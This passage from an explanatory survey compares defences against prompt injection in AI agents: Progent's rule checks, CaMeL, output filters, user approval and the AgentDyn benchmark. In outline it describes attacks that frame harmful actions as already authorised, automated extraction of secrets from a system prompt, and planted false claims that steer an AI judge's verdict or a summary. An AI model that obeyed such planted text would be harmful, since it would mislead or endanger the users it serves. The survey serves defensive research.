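The weak point is the language model that proposes new rules, because it reads the same untrusted content as the agent. Progent therefore uses conventional software to compare the old and new rules. If A(P) is the set of tool calls that the rules P allow, Progent accepts new rules P′ automatically only when

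A(P′) ⊆ A(P),

which means that the new rules allow nothing the old ones did not. Any other change needs approval. In the example, someone has to approve the new tools, but not the restriction to one Slack account.

With GPT-4o as the agent, Progent reduced the attack success rate on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 1.0%, even though the test automatically approved every new permission. The rules the model wrote from the user's request alone, before reading any untrusted content, reduced the rate to 2.5%. So for many tasks, the request already shows which actions the agent needs.

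Rules about tool calls cannot depend on why the agent makes a call. *Agent-Sentry* (2026), which presents a rival system, describes a case where some legitimate tasks and an attack both send something to a person called Lily. Allowing this lets the attack through, but forbidding it breaks the legitimate tasks. On a test with such cases, Progent stopped 97.7% of attacks, but the agent completed only 69.2% of its tasks.

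### Testing Progent with an adaptive attack

Narisetty and colleagues point out that developers had tested most defences of this kind mainly on static attacks, which made many detectors look far stronger than they were. They therefore attacked Progent with text written to defeat it. The text described the harmful action as necessary and already authorised, to try to persuade the model that updates the rules to allow it.

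The agent was Qwen2.5-7B, a small free model that also wrote Progent's rules. The researchers took eight user tasks from each of three AgentDojo settings, paired each one with every attacker goal for that setting, and ran the experiment three times. The table gives the averages.

| Setting | Attack success, no defence | Attack success, Progent | Adaptive attack success, Progent | Tasks completed under attack, no defence | Tasks completed under attack, Progent |
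|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% | 31.9% | 31.9% |
| Slack | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% | 47.5% | 20.8% |
| Office workspace | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 56.3% | 28.5% |
| Average | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% | 45.2% | 27.1% |

The adaptive attack did worse than the standard one on average, but this may be due more to the attack than to Progent. Narisetty and colleagues suspect that the attack's polite disguise also made the agent less likely to obey. The attack was one handwritten template, aimed at a known weakness but never revised in response to failures, whereas Nasr and colleagues' search program could make 800 attempts at a single scenario. The test also did not include an attack that used only permitted actions, which is the obvious way around a set of rules.

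Progent also required about 15 times as many calls to the model. The researchers work for LaunchSafe, which is building its own security tools on the same principle, and they describe the results as preliminary. The experiment supports Shi and colleagues' finding on a weaker model but does not show that Progent would withstand a persistent attacker.

### Checking what comes out

Code can also check a model's replies before anyone sees them. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026) put three secrets, including a login token and a database access code, in a chatbot's system prompt. An automated attacker then tried to extract them through direct injection, by chatting with the bot. The chatbot and the attacker both used Gemini 2.5 Pro with its safety filters off. The attacker sent ten messages a round for up to 500 rounds and built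 new messages from the most successful old ones.

Every defence that relied on the model to keep the secrets eventually failed when used alone. Written warnings lasted 49 rounds, tags around the user's message 84, and a stated order of priority 247. Repeating the security rules after the user's message lasted 277 rounds. A filter on incoming messages, which combined keyword rules with a language model, failed after 39. But a simple check that blocked any reply containing text from the system prompt let no secrets through in a reported 15,000 attacks. (The paper describes six runs of 5,000 attacks, which would make 30,000.)

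The task suited this check very well because the developer knew the exact secrets in advance and the bot never had a good reason to reveal them. The researchers also measured leaks by searching replies for the same kind of exact match as the filter. If the model had spelled out the token letter by letter or encoded it, the reply would have passed the filter and counted as safe. Deep and colleagues acknowledge this. The result of zero leaks therefore shows that the filter reliably blocks exact copies, but secrets may have leaked in other forms.

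The evidence on the other defences is also mixed. When the researchers combined them all without the output check, 23 of 5,000 attacks leaked fragments of the prompt, but none leaked a complete secret. The worst leak scored 0.1 on a scale where a single complete secret scored 0.3.

An output check takes little effort to add and is worth having for passwords and access codes. It would not protect most of Anna's mailbox, because nobody can list every private sentence in it, and she often wants her assistant to repeat what her emails contain. Deep and colleagues also give the more widely applicable advice to keep secrets from the model. A secret that the model never receives cannot leak from its replies, so developers should let ordinary software hold the access codes and use them on the model's behalf.

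### Asking the user

When fixed rules can't settle whether an action is legitimate, the software can ask the user. In Shi and colleagues' AgentDojo tests, only 6% of Progent's rule changes needed approval, and careful human review reduced the attack success rate to 0%. But the reviewer in these tests would never allow unrestricted payments or approve a malicious address, so the result doesn't show how well ordinary users would do.

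The main test approved every proposed rule automatically, so it represents the opposite kind of user, someone who agrees to everything. Attacks still succeeded only 1.0% of the time, mostly because the model that proposed the rules seldom proposed one that allowed what the attacker wanted. If an attacker does get the model to propose such a rule, a user who approves by habit adds no protection.

Narisetty and colleagues warn of such approval fatigue but did not measure it. It is plausible if hostile requests are rare. If Anna's assistant asked for approval 20 times a day and one request in 2,000 was hostile, she would face a hostile request about once every 100 days, after approving nearly 2,000 legitimate ones. It would help to ask her less often and to show her the exact recipient and file from the tool call rather than a description written by the model, which might repeat the attacker's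 excuse.

Approval is hard to avoid when the user wants the agent to act on what it reads, for example by adding any meeting mentioned in an email to the calendar. Narisetty and colleagues consider such tasks the deepest unsolved problem for this approach.

### What each method costs

AgentDojo understates how much restrictions hinder an agent, because only six of its 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan after reading something. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) introduced 60 tasks that all require this. They involve shopping, managing software on GitHub and everyday errands, and each includes a helpful instruction from a third party, such as a shop's request to log in before paying. The table shows how agents did with each defence. The attacks used AgentDojo's standard template.

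| Defence | Tasks completed, GPT-4o | Attack success, GPT-4o | Tasks completed, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Attack success, Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3% | 37.8% | 51.7% | 20.6% |
| Spotlighting | 55.0% | 27.6% | 58.3% | 16.9% |
| Prompt Guard 2 | 60.0% | 27.2% | 58.3% | 14.5% |
| PIGuard | 10.0% | 1.7% | 11.7% | 1.8% |
| DRIFT | 30.0% | 0.8% | 36.7% | 1.1% |
| Progent | 6.7% | 1.7% | 25.0% | 1.6% |
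| CaMeL | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

CaMeL's perfect security score is no evidence of protection here, because its agent completed no tasks and so had few chances to do harm. Its fixed program could not include steps that became necessary only after the agent had read something. Progent can adapt, but the model that wrote its rules made more mistakes when there were more tools, and over a long task those mistakes blocked almost everything the agent needed. DRIFT kept the agent more useful, and it also gave some protection against AutoDojo's adaptive attacks. Three of AgentDyn's researchers had also developed DRIFT, so an independent comparison would be welcome.

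Li and colleagues chose tasks that are hard to complete with a fixed plan, while AgentDojo's tasks happen to suit fixed plans. How much a fixed plan limits an agent in practice depends on the work. A company that uses an agent to pay invoices in a set way could plan every step in advance, but an assistant that books travel across unfamiliar websites could not.

Stronger models write better programs, so CaMeL should reduce their task completion less, at least on tasks that don't depend on instructions the model hasn't read when it plans. In Peters-Gill and colleagues' tests on industrial maintenance tasks, CaMeL lowered the completion rate by 21.6 percentage points on average across five models, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5.

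### When the output is a verdict or a summary

All these restrictions are designed to stop the agent from taking actions it should not take. But an AI judge is allowed to give a verdict, and an attacker only needs that verdict to be wrong. Suppose a developer builds an advert checker on CaMeL's design. The program uses the reading model to check whether an advert breaks the rules, then rejects the advert if it does and publishes it if it doesn't. A false claim of compliance in a scam advert cannot add a step to this program, but it can change the model's answer, in which case the interpreter publishes the scam even though it has run the program correctly.

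Peters-Gill and colleagues call this "branch steering" and do not count it as a breach of the guarantee they prove, because publishing was one of the planned options. But an AI judge's whole job is to choose between those options, and the guarantee does not protect that choice from manipulation.

Summaries have the same weakness. CaMeL could stop Anna's assistant from paying a stranger. But if a planted sentence led the assistant to write in its summary that her accountant had new bank details, Anna might make the payment herself. Narisetty and colleagues note that CaMeL's designers explicitly exclude such attacks on text from CaMeL's scope. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) identifies the same gap as a main limitation of Progent.

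Shi and colleagues also left out two AgentDojo attacks that steer the agent towards a particular hotel. They argue that an attacker who controls the information about a hotel can change it without prompt injection, and that a person would be fooled too. This argument is fair for a believable lie about the hotel, but less convincing for text that a person would never see or would recognise as absurd. Software can delete comments and invisible text before the model reads the content, but visible false claims would remain.

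A second model that checks the same content may not help much either. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) tested this on agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen. One model inspected a web page's code and another inspected a screenshot, both of which the attacker could influence. The models struggled to tell fake cookie notices from real ones without also flagging harmless pages. A separate attack that altered an image's pixels got past even the strictest version of the check.

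Independent evidence, such as the real web addresses in Koide and colleagues' phishing defence, has to come from a source the attacker cannot alter. For code, it could be the result of a test that runs the program. For the change in bank details, it could be a call to the accountant on a number Anna already has. Such evidence can contradict a false claim, however persuasively the claim is worded. But no comparable evidence exists for some judgements, such as whether a scientific paper is original enough to publish.

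Developers can also limit what happens automatically after a verdict. An AI advert checker might be allowed to reject adverts on its own but have to refer any it would approve from new advertisers to a person, so that manipulating the checker isn't enough to get such an advert published. This protects the public but takes more staff time and slows decisions. The reviewer has to examine the advert and the independent evidence, because the AI's explanation of its verdict may repeat the advertiser's false claim.
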